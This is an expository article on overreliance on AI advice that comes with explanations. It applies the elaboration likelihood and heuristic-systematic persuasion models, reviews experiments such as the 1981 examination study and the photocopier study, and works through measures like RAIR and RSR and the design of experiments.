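# Dual-process persuasion theories as an explanation of why people accept wrong AI advice when it comes with reasons

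## What is overreliance on explained AI advice, and what do the two theories of persuasion say?

Overreliance on AI is the acceptance of AI advice that is wrong. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which a person making a decision sees an AI system's recommendation and can follow or ignore it. Many systems also show an explanation, meaning anything presented as the reason for the advice, such as highlighted words, a chart of how much each input counted, or a paragraph of prose. In several experiments, users accepted more advice, including wrong advice, when it came with an explanation, as Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021. Designers had hoped that explanations would help users catch the system's mistakes.

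One proposed reason for overreliance is that people who lack the time, ability or wish to check an explanation may take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. This competence-cue account borrows from two psychological theories of persuasion developed around 1980, the elaboration likelihood model (ELM) and the heuristic-systematic model (HSM).

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. One question was how many grains of rice Sue would put on the last square of a Go board if she put one on the first square and doubled the amount on each following square. The answer depends on the size of the board, and ChatGPT made a wrong assumption about it. In an example of overreliance, a participant who used systems like ChatGPT every day judged the answer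 correct and noticed the error only after checking sources.

In the first part of the study, ChatGPT's opening answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 they gave when agreeing with right ones. Another participant called explanations "very important for having reliability on the answer".

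The rice puzzle alone cannot show that the reasoning persuaded people, because ChatGPT explains its answers by default and there was no answer without an explanation for comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with 308 people in which only some answers came with explanations. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

### Measuring overreliance

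The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of trials with wrong advice on which the person's final answer matches that advice. This measures behavior, which can differ from the attitude people report when asked how much they trust the system. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, or may trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them.

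The plain measure has a weakness of its own. Suppose a person gives the same wrong answer as the AI. Perhaps the AI talked them out of a right answer, or perhaps they would have got it wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then looked only at trials on which the first answer and the advice disagreed, and computed two ratios:

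- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of one's own errors that one corrects by following right advice. Take all trials with a wrong first answer and right advice, and count how many end in a right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of one's own right answers that one keeps against wrong advice. Take all trials with a right first answer and wrong advice, and count how many end in a right answer.

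Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Under this stricter definition, overreliance is 1 minus RSR, the share of right answers that people gave up.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a reader sorts 20 hotel reviews into genuine and fake with help from an AI that is right about 12 and wrong about 8. The reader then sorts another 20 equally difficult reviews, this time with an explanation attached to each piece of advice.

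| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Trials, no explanation | Trials, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 | 2 |
| Right | Right | Right | 6 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, the reader accepts wrong advice on 5 of the 8 trials where the AI errs, or 62.5%. But on three of those five, the reader already had the wrong answer, so the advice changed nothing. RAIR is 3 out of 6, or 50%, and RSR is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

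With explanations, acceptance of wrong advice rises to 6 out of 8 (75%). RAIR rises to 4 out of 6 (67%) and RSR falls to 2 out of 5 (40%). The reader follows the AI more often whether it is right or wrong. Final accuracy is 12 out of 20 in both sets, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

Two cruder measures would mislead in a different way, because they don't distinguish agreeing with correct advice from agreeing with wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on people's inflated view of their own competence, defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer. In the invented example, agreement rises from 70% to 80% and switching rises from 5 out of 11 to 7 out of 11.

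Real results do not always match the invented ones. Schemmer and colleagues gave 199 people 16 hotel reviews each, with advice that was wrong half the time. For half the participants, the system also highlighted the words that most influenced its verdict. These feature-based explanations were produced with LIME, one of the most common methods for the purpose. With the highlights, RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 72% to 69%, a drop well within chance. Self-reported trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

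Explanations that included examples came closer to the invented pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), they produced higher RAIR than feature-based explanations and lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise (the fall in RSR could be from 1 to 25 per cent), but their directions show why both ratios are needed, because people corrected more of their own errors and also gave up more of their own right answers.

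More recent evidence is less alarming about wrong advice, at least in one setting. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest rise in overreliance.

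The answer-twice procedure is now standard; 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it. If overreliance depends on not thinking, this procedure could understate it, because participants who have just worked out their own answer have already done some of the thinking that people who lean on an AI tend to skip.

The puzzle is greater when a language model writes the explanation. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the same hotel reviews and had ChatGPT write a paragraph on why a review deserved the label it got. ChatGPT could have written such a paragraph for either label, so readers cannot tell whether the advice is right just because it comes with a plausible reason. They could still learn something by comparing the reason with the review, but that takes work, and the two persuasion theories describe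 what people do when they skip it.

### The elaboration likelihood model

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many findings that were hard to reconcile. An expert speaker sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes less, and sometimes made no difference, and nobody could predict which. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that much depends on how carefully the audience thinks about the content. They call this elaboration, which means relating the arguments to what one already knows and judging their merits. It lies on a continuum from giving the arguments no thought to examining every one and working the results into one's existing beliefs.

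They start by assuming that people want to hold correct attitudes. But nobody can examine every message they receive in a day. Where a person falls on the continuum depends on two conditions.

Motivation is the wish to think the message through. It is higher when the topic affects the person directly or when they alone are responsible for the judgement. It is also higher in people with a strong need for cognition, a stable liking for effortful thinking that psychologists measure by questionnaire. Ability falls when the person is distracted or the message is hard to follow, and rises with knowledge of the topic. Careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so a person who badly wants to judge a message on its merits but does not know the subject may have to rely on a shortcut.

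The shortcut is a cue, a feature of the message or its source that sways people's judgement without their assessing the content. A speaker's fame or good looks can be cues. When elaboration is high, persuasion follows what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. People respond to good arguments with favourable thoughts and to bad ones with objections, and the balance of these thoughts changes their attitude. When elaboration is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route. A cue then either leads people to associate the position with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, or allows a quick inference such as "an expert said so, so it is probably right". Elaboration varies by degree, and cues matter more the less people examine the arguments.

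The same part of a message can serve as an argument for one person and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons why a brand is best. Smokers over fifty who worry about their health might read the reasons and, if the reasons are good, change their minds by the central route. Teenagers who do not smoke might not read them and still come away with a slightly better opinion of the brand, because twenty reasons sounds like a lot. The competence-cue account applies the same idea to AI, in that a person who does not examine the AI's reasons can still notice that it gave some.

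Attitudes formed by the central route should also last longer, resist later counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than those formed by the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo argue that careful thinking repeatedly draws on a person's knowledge of the topic, which ties the new attitude firmly to that knowledge, whereas a cue needs to connect with it only once, if at all. If so, people who accept wrong AI advice because of a cue should be fairly easy to talk out of it later. The experiments on hotel reviews do not test this, because they record the final decision within moments of the advice.

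Careful thinking can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In the model, it can be relatively objective or it can be biased, for instance when one of the possible conclusions is threatening. Even a fair-minded reader may lack the one fact that would expose an argument as bad. The theory therefore allows for two ways of accepting wrong AI advice. A user may accept it without weighing the explanation, or may weigh the explanation and find it convincing. Only the first fits the competence-cue account.

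Many experiments on AI advice keep ability low on purpose. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer unaided, because people usually consult an AI about things they do not know. People sorting the hotel reviews without help are right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Participants in such experiments may be willing to check an explanation but have little knowledge to check it against. According to the ELM, cues should be persuasive under these conditions.

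### The examination experiment of 1981

The best-known evidence for the ELM comes from a study that varied cues and arguments separately. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told 145 University of Missouri students that the new chancellor wanted advice on university policy. The students believed they were rating the sound quality of recorded policy statements. They all heard the same male speaker propose that seniors be required to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, which students were unlikely to welcome.

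The experimenters varied three things:

- **Personal involvement.** Half the students learned that changes would come the following year, and so might affect them. The other half learned that changes would come in ten years.
- **Source expertise.** The report behind the recording came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
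- **Argument quality.** Both versions had eight arguments and the same length. The strong version offered statistics and evidence, for example that such examinations had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The weak one leaned on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken the examination and now had a prestigious academic job.

Each group of students received a different combination of the three. The students then rated the proposal, and the experimenters put the ratings on a common scale where positive numbers are favourable.

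| Involvement | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Low | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

A comparison group of 18 students who heard no message scored −0.18.

On average, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points among students whom the change might affect, while the expert source added only about 0.1. Among students whom it would not affect, the expert source added about 0.7 points and strong arguments about 0.3. The interactions of personal relevance with argument strength, F(1, 137) = 6.05, and with source expertise, F(1, 137) = 3.92, were both statistically significant. Later work on AI explanations is based on the same logic, that cues should matter most when elaboration is low and argument quality should matter most when it is high.

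The result is less clear than its reputation suggests. The interaction for expertise only just reached statistical significance, with about 18 students in each cell. Only two groups had significantly more favourable attitudes than students who heard no message, and both were highly involved students who heard strong arguments. Under low involvement, attitudes were more favourable with the expert source than with the high school class, but not significantly more favourable than with no message. Part of the expert source's advantage may have come from students dismissing the high school class. An AI explanation that works as a cue would have to raise acceptance above what the advice achieves without an explanation.

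In secondary results, involvement made no difference to how many arguments the students could recall, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. The uninvolved students had evidently taken in the arguments but given them less weight. Showing that users have read an AI's explanation therefore does not show that they have evaluated it.

The students also judged the speaker's qualifications partly by what he said. Those who heard strong arguments rated him 7.6 out of 11, and those who heard weak ones rated him 4.9. The description of the source made a smaller difference, 6.8 against 5.7. People can thus infer competence from the content of a message, which complicates any claim that belief in an AI's competence must come from the mere presence of an explanation.

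Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments by pretesting which ones prompted mostly favourable thoughts. "Strong" therefore means convincing to students who think about the argument, whether or not it is sound. A fluent explanation for a wrong answer can be strong in this sense.

### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken, a psychologist then at the University of Toronto, drew a similar distinction at about the same time. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) separated systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "statements by experts can usually be trusted." Such rules save effort, but they sometimes lead people to accept a conclusion they would have rejected on closer inspection. Chaiken expected people to make the extra effort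 when a wrong judgement would matter to them.

In the first of two experiments, students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome position, either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference to them. The other students changed their opinions more when the administrator was likable, and the number of arguments made no significant difference.

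About ten days later, a caller posing as an opinion pollster asked the same students for their views again. Among students with little at stake who had read the likable administrator's message, the average shift in opinion had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65 on a 15-point scale. Among those who had expected to discuss the topic, the shifts held roughly steady. This fits both theories, which hold that opinions based on a cue fade faster than opinions based on arguments.

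The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. The separate comparisons matched Chaiken's predictions, but the interactions that would show a difference between the two groups were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25). In a second experiment with 80 students, the interaction was significant. Students with little at stake were persuaded more by one argument from a likable speaker than by five from an unlikable one (4.68 against 2.18 points). The order was reversed for students with more at stake, but that difference was not significant.

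Petty and colleagues also objected that the number of arguments may have worked as a cue, because a reader can notice that six arguments is a lot without thinking about any of them. They therefore held the number at eight and varied only the quality. The same objection applies to AI experiments that compare long explanations with short ones.

The HSM took its full form over the following decade, especially in a 1989 chapter that Chaiken wrote with Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly. Its central idea, the sufficiency principle, is that people think until they close the gap between the confidence they have and the confidence they want. Suppose a reader wants to be 70% sure before accepting a piece of advice. If a rule of thumb already makes them 75% sure, they have no reason to keep thinking. If the same reader is making a medical decision and wants to be 95% sure, the rule leaves a gap, and they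 will start evaluating the arguments if they are able to. Anything that lowers their current confidence also widens the gap.

A rule of thumb can influence a judgement only if the person has learned it (availability), it comes to mind at the time (accessibility), and it fits the case at hand (applicability). For the competence-cue account, the rule would have to be something like "a system that can explain itself knows what it is doing". Someone who has never formed this belief, or who has learned that chatbots can justify anything, should not respond to the cue, even if they think little about the advice.

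In the model, people can also use rules of thumb and careful analysis at the same time, and three hypotheses describe what happens when they do. To illustrate them with the examination proposal, suppose a student knows that a distinguished commission wrote the report and also reads it carefully.

Under the **additivity** hypothesis, both sources of judgement contribute. If the arguments are good, the student is more favourable than they would be with only the commission's name or only the arguments.

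Under the **attenuation** hypothesis, careful reading overrides the rule. The student sees that the arguments are poor, which is direct evidence against the proposal, so the commission's reputation no longer has much influence.

Under the **bias** hypothesis, the rule affects how the student judges the arguments. The arguments are ambiguous, and the student expects a distinguished commission to make sense, so the student reads them charitably and finds them better than if a high school class had written them.

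The bias hypothesis is perhaps the most interesting for AI. Feature-based explanations are often ambiguous. A highlighted word in a hotel review might be a sign that the review is fake, or it might mean nothing. A reader who already believes the system is competent could study the highlights closely and find support for a wrong verdict.

### Where the models differ, and why System 1 and System 2 are something else

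The ELM and the HSM agree on much, and the 1981 results fit both. Involved students largely ignored the source of the report, which Petty and Cacioppo would call the trade-off between elaboration and cues, and an HSM theorist could call attenuation. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski goes further, arguing that cues and arguments are both just evidence, which people handle in a single process.

The two theories differ on how cues affect people who read carefully. On the ELM, a cue's direct effect should weaken as people examine the content more closely, though it need not disappear, and the cue may also take on another role, such as biasing their thoughts. On the HSM, a rule of thumb can still have a separate influence on careful readers as long as the content does not contradict it. So if explanations still raised acceptance among people who had read them carefully, this would fit additivity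 better than a simple trade-off.

The HSM also defines shortcuts more narrowly. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule. The peripheral route includes such rules and many other processes, such as simple association with something pleasant, which requires no belief about the source. The competence-cue account is closer to the HSM in this respect because it involves a belief about what explanations indicate.

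The HSM also offers a reason why people stop evaluating a message, which the ELM spells out less. Chaiken's first experiment may hint at this. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, likability made little difference when there were six arguments, but with only two, the likable administrator produced a shift of 2.20 points and the unlikable one 0.48. Perhaps two arguments left these students less confident than they wanted to be, so they also relied on the administrator's likability. The three-way interaction behind this reading was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is a suggestion at most.

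Papers on AI often replace both theories with a looser contrast between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate, using labels that Daniel Kahneman popularized. For example, one possible explanation for overreliance that Kim and colleagues mention is that participants rely on heuristics such as fluency instead of engaging in System 2 thinking. The contrast does little harm as shorthand, but it doesn't separate how much people think from what they think about.

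Petty and Cacioppo explicitly say that their two routes are not the same as automatic and controlled processing. They give the example of a student who has not prepared for a multiple-choice test and reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "b" is due because "c" has come up twice already. This reasoning is conscious and may take effort, but it is peripheral because it does not concern the subject of the test. In the HSM, too, a person can knowingly apply a rule of thumb, as when a patient decides to go along with the specialist.

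The same can happen with AI advice. A user might spend two minutes considering how confident the system sounds, how detailed its answer is and which company made it, without ever asking whether the reasons support the conclusion. This looks like careful, System 2 thinking, but under the ELM it is the peripheral route, and the user may accept wrong advice even after a long pause. Time spent on an explanation is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked it. Better evidence would come from an experiment like the one in 1981, in which researchers vary the quality of the reasons and see whether acceptance changes with it.

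## How could an explanation signal competence, and what would show that it does?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced the competence-cue account to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They doubted that users would study each explanation, because people prefer to avoid the effort. They proposed that users instead form an overall view of how competent the AI is and follow its advice on that basis. In some studies, they wrote, people took explanations as "a general signal of competence", so that the mere presence of an explanation could increase overreliance.

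Buçinca and colleagues had little evidence that people take explanations as a sign that an AI is competent. In support, they cited only the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. People would do this if they took explanations as a sign of competence, but also if they read the explanations and found them convincing. Their own experiment, on interfaces that make people think before accepting advice, could not separate the two possibilities because every version that offered advice also offered an explanation.

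### The MATCH model and the explainability heuristic

Buçinca and colleagues reasoned in terms of System 1 and System 2. The link to the ELM and the HSM came a year later, when Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, used both theories to describe how people come to trust an AI. They called their model MATCH, for model, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. Their illustration is an imaginary app, HealthChecker, which suggests a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. The model has five steps:

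1. The AI has attributes that ought to determine how far people trust it. These are its ability, the intentions behind it, and the integrity of its process, meaning whether it reaches its conclusions in an appropriate way.
2. The system has affordances, which are the means by which users can learn about those attributes. They include the AI's output, features that make its workings transparent, and the ways in which users can interact with it.
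3. Through these affordances users meet cues, meaning any information that can contribute to trust. One of HealthChecker's cues is an explanation that lists the symptoms that counted most towards the diagnosis.
4. Users process the cue, either by evaluating it carefully or by applying a heuristic, a rule of thumb that links the cue to trustworthiness.
5. They arrive at a judgement of trust.

The rule about explanations is the "explainability heuristic", which links being explainable with being capable. Liao and Sundar credit it to earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, and illustrate it with two imagined users of HealthChecker. Jessie, a doctor, knows enough to judge whether the listed symptoms support the diagnosis. Eric, a patient who likes new technology but knows little about medicine or AI, may notice only that the app has given reasons and conclude that it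 must be good at diagnosis.

HealthChecker's designers include the explanation to show that its process has integrity, but Eric mistakenly takes it as evidence of the system's ability. A system that gives clear reasons can still often make wrong diagnoses, and accuracy doesn't require giving reasons.

Liao and Sundar call a rule of thumb "unfounded" only if there is little evidence for it or it is unlikely to hold, which depends on the user and the situation. For example, people tend to think an AI is competent when it agrees with them. That is reasonable for experts, whose own judgement is usually right, but not for novices. Liao and Sundar consider the explainability heuristic generally unfounded. To test whether a cue misleads people, they suggest varying the AI's quality and checking whether trust changes with it. If people trust a good system and a bad one equally because both give explanations,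 the explanations are misleading them.

Simple probability shows when the rule would be sound. Suppose an AI is right three times out of four, so the odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 1. The presence of an explanation multiplies these odds by the ratio

P(explanation | right answer) / P(explanation | wrong answer).

If the AI could explain 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, an explanation would raise the odds that an answer was right from 3:1 to 9:1, and the user could be 90% sure of it instead of 75%. But if a chatbot explains every answer, the presence of an explanation is no reason to be more confident. People may have learned from dealing with other people to treat an explanation as a sign of competence, because people often struggle to explain what they don't understand.

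Liao and Sundar also recommend cues that take more effort to produce, because these are harder to fake. In 2022 they judged that a well-designed display of explanations takes more effort than a figure for the AI's accuracy. Language models have since made prose explanations very easy to produce, which is another reason to think the rule has become less reliable.

MATCH is a conceptual model, and Liao and Sundar ran no experiment to test it. They also suggest that transparency might raise trust for another reason. Eric might think that a company willing to show its reasons has good intentions, or that the app works in a sensible way. He would then accept more advice without believing the AI was more accurate or competent.

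*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) describes the two persuasion theories as the most popular psychological approaches to how people respond to persuasion by conversational agents. Some versions of the idea that an explanation signals competence are looser than the original. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work showing that users given long written explanations tend to believe plausible-sounding ones without examining their accuracy or logic. Users have to read at least some of an explanation to find it plausible, so this is not quite the same as responding to its presence. Both can happen when elaboration is low. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Petty (2020) lists relying on the first plausible piece of evidence as a low-effort strategy. Giving users an empty explanation, which looks like a reason but contains none, can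 help distinguish the two responses.

### The other roles of an explanation

An explanation can serve as a cue or an argument. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, a variable can also change how much people think, and in what direction. How acceptance should change when the reasons get worse depends on which of these roles the explanation plays.

| Role of the explanation | What the reader does | Effect of making the reasons worse |
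|---|---|---|
| Cue | Notices that there is an explanation and infers that the AI is competent | Little or none |
| Argument | Judges whether the reasons support the advice | Acceptance falls |
| Prompt to think more | Examines something they would have skipped | Acceptance falls more sharply |
| Reason to stop thinking | Treats the matter as settled | Acceptance falls less, or not at all |
| Bias | Reads the reasons in the light of a belief that the AI is competent | Small while the reasons are ambiguous, larger once they are plainly bad |

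An explanation could prompt one person to think and stop another from thinking. Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, give the example of rhetorical questions, which make unmotivated readers think more but interrupt readers who are already thinking hard. Under the HSM's sufficiency principle, an explanation could end someone's thinking early if its presence alone made them confident enough.

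Briñol and Petty add to the original model the idea that some variables affect how much people trust the thoughts they already have. In one experiment, participants read strong arguments for phosphate detergents and learned only afterwards who had supplied them. Those told it was a government consumer agency were more confident in their own thoughts, and more persuaded, than those told it was a phosphate manufacturer. An AI explanation might similarly make users surer of a hunch they already have. If the user's thoughts about the advice were unfavourable, the extra confidence would make them less likely to accept it.

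The ELM allows an explanation to play so many roles that researchers can fit almost any result to it afterwards. To test it fairly, they have to specify in advance which role they expect the explanation to play, and for which readers.

### How a cue can bias careful reading

In *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) tested the HSM's bias hypothesis by giving participants a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine and varying three factors.

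Some participants learned that they were in a small group whose opinions would count heavily, and that the machine would go on sale in their area. The others learned that they were in a large group, that individual opinions mattered little, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. The description came either from *Consumer Reports*, a credible source, or from a promotional pamphlet by Kmart, a discount store. Its arguments were strong, weak, or an ambiguous mix. Participants then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

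When the task was unimportant, only the source affected the ratings. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, add that this effect did not depend on the participants' thoughts about the product. The participants seem to have inferred directly from the source's credibility that the machine was good.

When the task was important, the source's effect depended on the arguments. If clear arguments contradicted the source, as when *Consumer Reports* gave weak ones, the arguments alone determined the ratings. If clear arguments agreed with the source, both affected the ratings. If the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced the ratings directly and also changed what people thought as they read. Participants had more favourable thoughts about the same mixed description when they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*.

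If an ambiguous AI explanation misled careful users in this way, telling them to read more carefully would not necessarily help.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Chaiken and Maheswaran could change the source without changing the description, whereas the feature of an AI explanation that is supposed to suggest competence comes with the content people read. To test whether believing that the system is competent biases how people read an explanation, researchers would have to change that belief in some other way, for instance by telling half the participants that the system has an excellent record, and then show everyone the same ambiguous explanation. They would also have to ask what participants thought as they read it, because the belief alone could raise acceptance.

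Careful people also seem to be choosier about cues. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues in which students learned from a poll that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, comprehensive exams. Students whom the exams would affect gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 people than to a poll of ten, while both polls swayed the other students equally. By analogy, telling users that an AI explains its wrong answers as readily as its right ones should weaken the explanation as a cue more for careful users than for careless ones.

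### Five predictions

Five predictions follow from the competence-cue account, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Showing an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice alike.** Readers who don't check the reasons cannot use them to tell good advice from bad. An experiment has to show the same advice with and without an explanation, include both right and wrong advice, and score the two separately. It also needs an empty explanation, because otherwise the rise could come from what the explanation says.

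2. **The quality of the explanation makes little difference when elaboration is low.** This takes at least two explanations of the same advice that differ in quality but match in length and format. It also takes a group of careful readers who respond to the difference. If even they don't, the explanations may be too similar for the test to work.

3. **The presence effect grows under time pressure or mental load and shrinks as motivation rises.** Researchers have to vary the pressure or the motivation as well as the presence of an explanation, assigning people to each combination at random. It is not enough to find that hurried people accept more advice, because they may do so with or without an explanation.

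4. **Explanations make people think the AI is more competent, and this belief accounts for the rise in acceptance.** Participants have to rate the AI's ability separately from its process and the intentions of its makers, and people who saw no explanation have to give the same ratings.

5. **People spend little time reading the explanation.** The experiment has to record how long they look at it. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds, so someone who accepts the advice after five seconds has not read it all.

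The second and third predictions are closest to the original persuasion experiments. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality mattered more to students who were more involved with the product, and whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary people mattered more to those who were less involved. These experiments also provide a way to check whether a manipulation has worked. Briñol and Petty explain that the more people think, the more their responses to strong and weak arguments differ. If a time limit does not reduce that difference, it probably has not reduced careful thinking.

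*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations significantly raised the share of people who followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the fall in overriding wrong advice was not significant. These results are compatible with explanations increasing reliance on right and wrong advice equally. The odds of following right advice rose by 26%. The odds of failing to override wrong advice rose by about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% fall to a 45% rise, which includes 26%. To show that the effects differ, researchers have to test the difference itself.

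Researchers usually check the prediction about believed competence with a mediation analysis. They estimate how much the explanation raises the competence rating and how strongly that rating predicts acceptance among people who saw the same type of explanation, then multiply the two to get the part of the effect that runs through the belief. This approach has a different problem, which is that participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned. Someone may rate the AI as competent because they have just decided to follow it, or because they found its reasons convincing. Researchers could test the prediction better by giving some participants reliable information about the AI's accuracy. If explanations work by suggesting competence, they should raise acceptance less among people who already know how competent the AI is.

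Reading time is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence. Someone who accepts advice quickly can't have read a long explanation carefully, but they may have ignored it altogether rather than inferred anything from its presence.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter gives people wrong advice with one of four explanations, or rather with none, an empty one, a poor one or a good one. The empty explanation is a sentence such as "The system chose this answer because its analysis supports it." The poor one contains a mistake that a careful reader would spot. The good one seems sound even to a careful reader, although it relies on a false claim that the reader has no means of checking. Half the participants work under conditions that keep elaboration low, and the rest have plenty of time and a reason to care about the answer. If the account is right, the share who accept the wrong advice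 might look like this:

| Explanation | Low elaboration | High elaboration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| Empty | 62% | 42% |
| Poor | 63% | 30% |
| Good | 65% | 55% |

The cleanest estimate of the presence effect compares the empty explanation with none. It is 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points when elaboration is low and 42 − 40 = 2 points when it is high. The interaction is the difference between these effects:

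(62 − 50) − (42 − 40) = 10 points.

The content effect compares the good explanation with the poor one. It is 65 − 63 = 2 points when elaboration is low and 55 − 30 = 25 points when it is high, so the interaction runs the other way:

(55 − 30) − (65 − 63) = 23 points.

If the experimenter had tested only the good explanation against none, a common design, acceptance would have risen by 15 points in both groups, from 50% to 65% in the first and from 40% to 55% in the second. The experimenter might have concluded that careful thought makes no difference, even though the first group mostly responded to the presence of an explanation and the second to its content. With only the poor explanation, acceptance would have risen by 13 points in the first group and fallen by 10 in the second.

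The same experiment should include right advice, but acceptance of it need not rise by 12 points. People accept right advice more often to begin with, which leaves less room for an increase. Going from 50% to 62% multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.63. If 70% of people in the low-elaboration group accepted right advice without an explanation, multiplying their odds by the same amount would bring acceptance to 79%, a rise of 9 points.

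If the empty explanation raised acceptance, people might have inferred competence from it, or the extra text might just have drawn their attention to the advice. Showing another group a neutral text of the same length, such as a note about the page layout, would help tell these apart. If the neutral text raised acceptance as much as the empty explanation did, the effect would not depend on the text looking like a reason.

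Finally, the experiment has to be large. If each participant makes one decision, detecting the 10-point interaction with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 760 people in each of the four groups involved, or just over 3,000 in all. The 23-point interaction takes about 136 per group. Having each person make many decisions reduces these numbers, but if a study with a few dozen people per group doesn't find the smaller interaction, that is weak evidence against it.

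## Does an explanation raise acceptance whatever it says?

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people respond to the mere presence of a reason. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason added no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

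When the experimenter had many more pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than no reason. Both persuasion theories can account for this, because a longer wait gives people more cause to think about what they heard. But the study has little to do with competence, since people don't need to judge a stranger's competence to decide whether to let them use the copier first. Langer and colleagues thought people were responding to the familiar form of the request without attending to its meaning. If users of AI do the same, an explanation could raise acceptance without changing their opinion of the AI.

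The paper had 1,514 citations by 2024, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The blogger complains that writers repeat the result without scepticism, and looked for replications but found a partial one. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) again had experimenters ask to go first at copying machines, but varied the kind of reason they gave. In the first study, with 82 people, some reasons produced less compliance than others, so people must have taken in at least part of what they heard.

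In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people tried a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations and one saw empty ones. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

However, an experiment with about ten people in each group can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. It could have missed a considerable advantage of real explanations over empty ones in how convincing they were. Eiband and colleagues also measured trust in the app rather than reliance on wrong advice.

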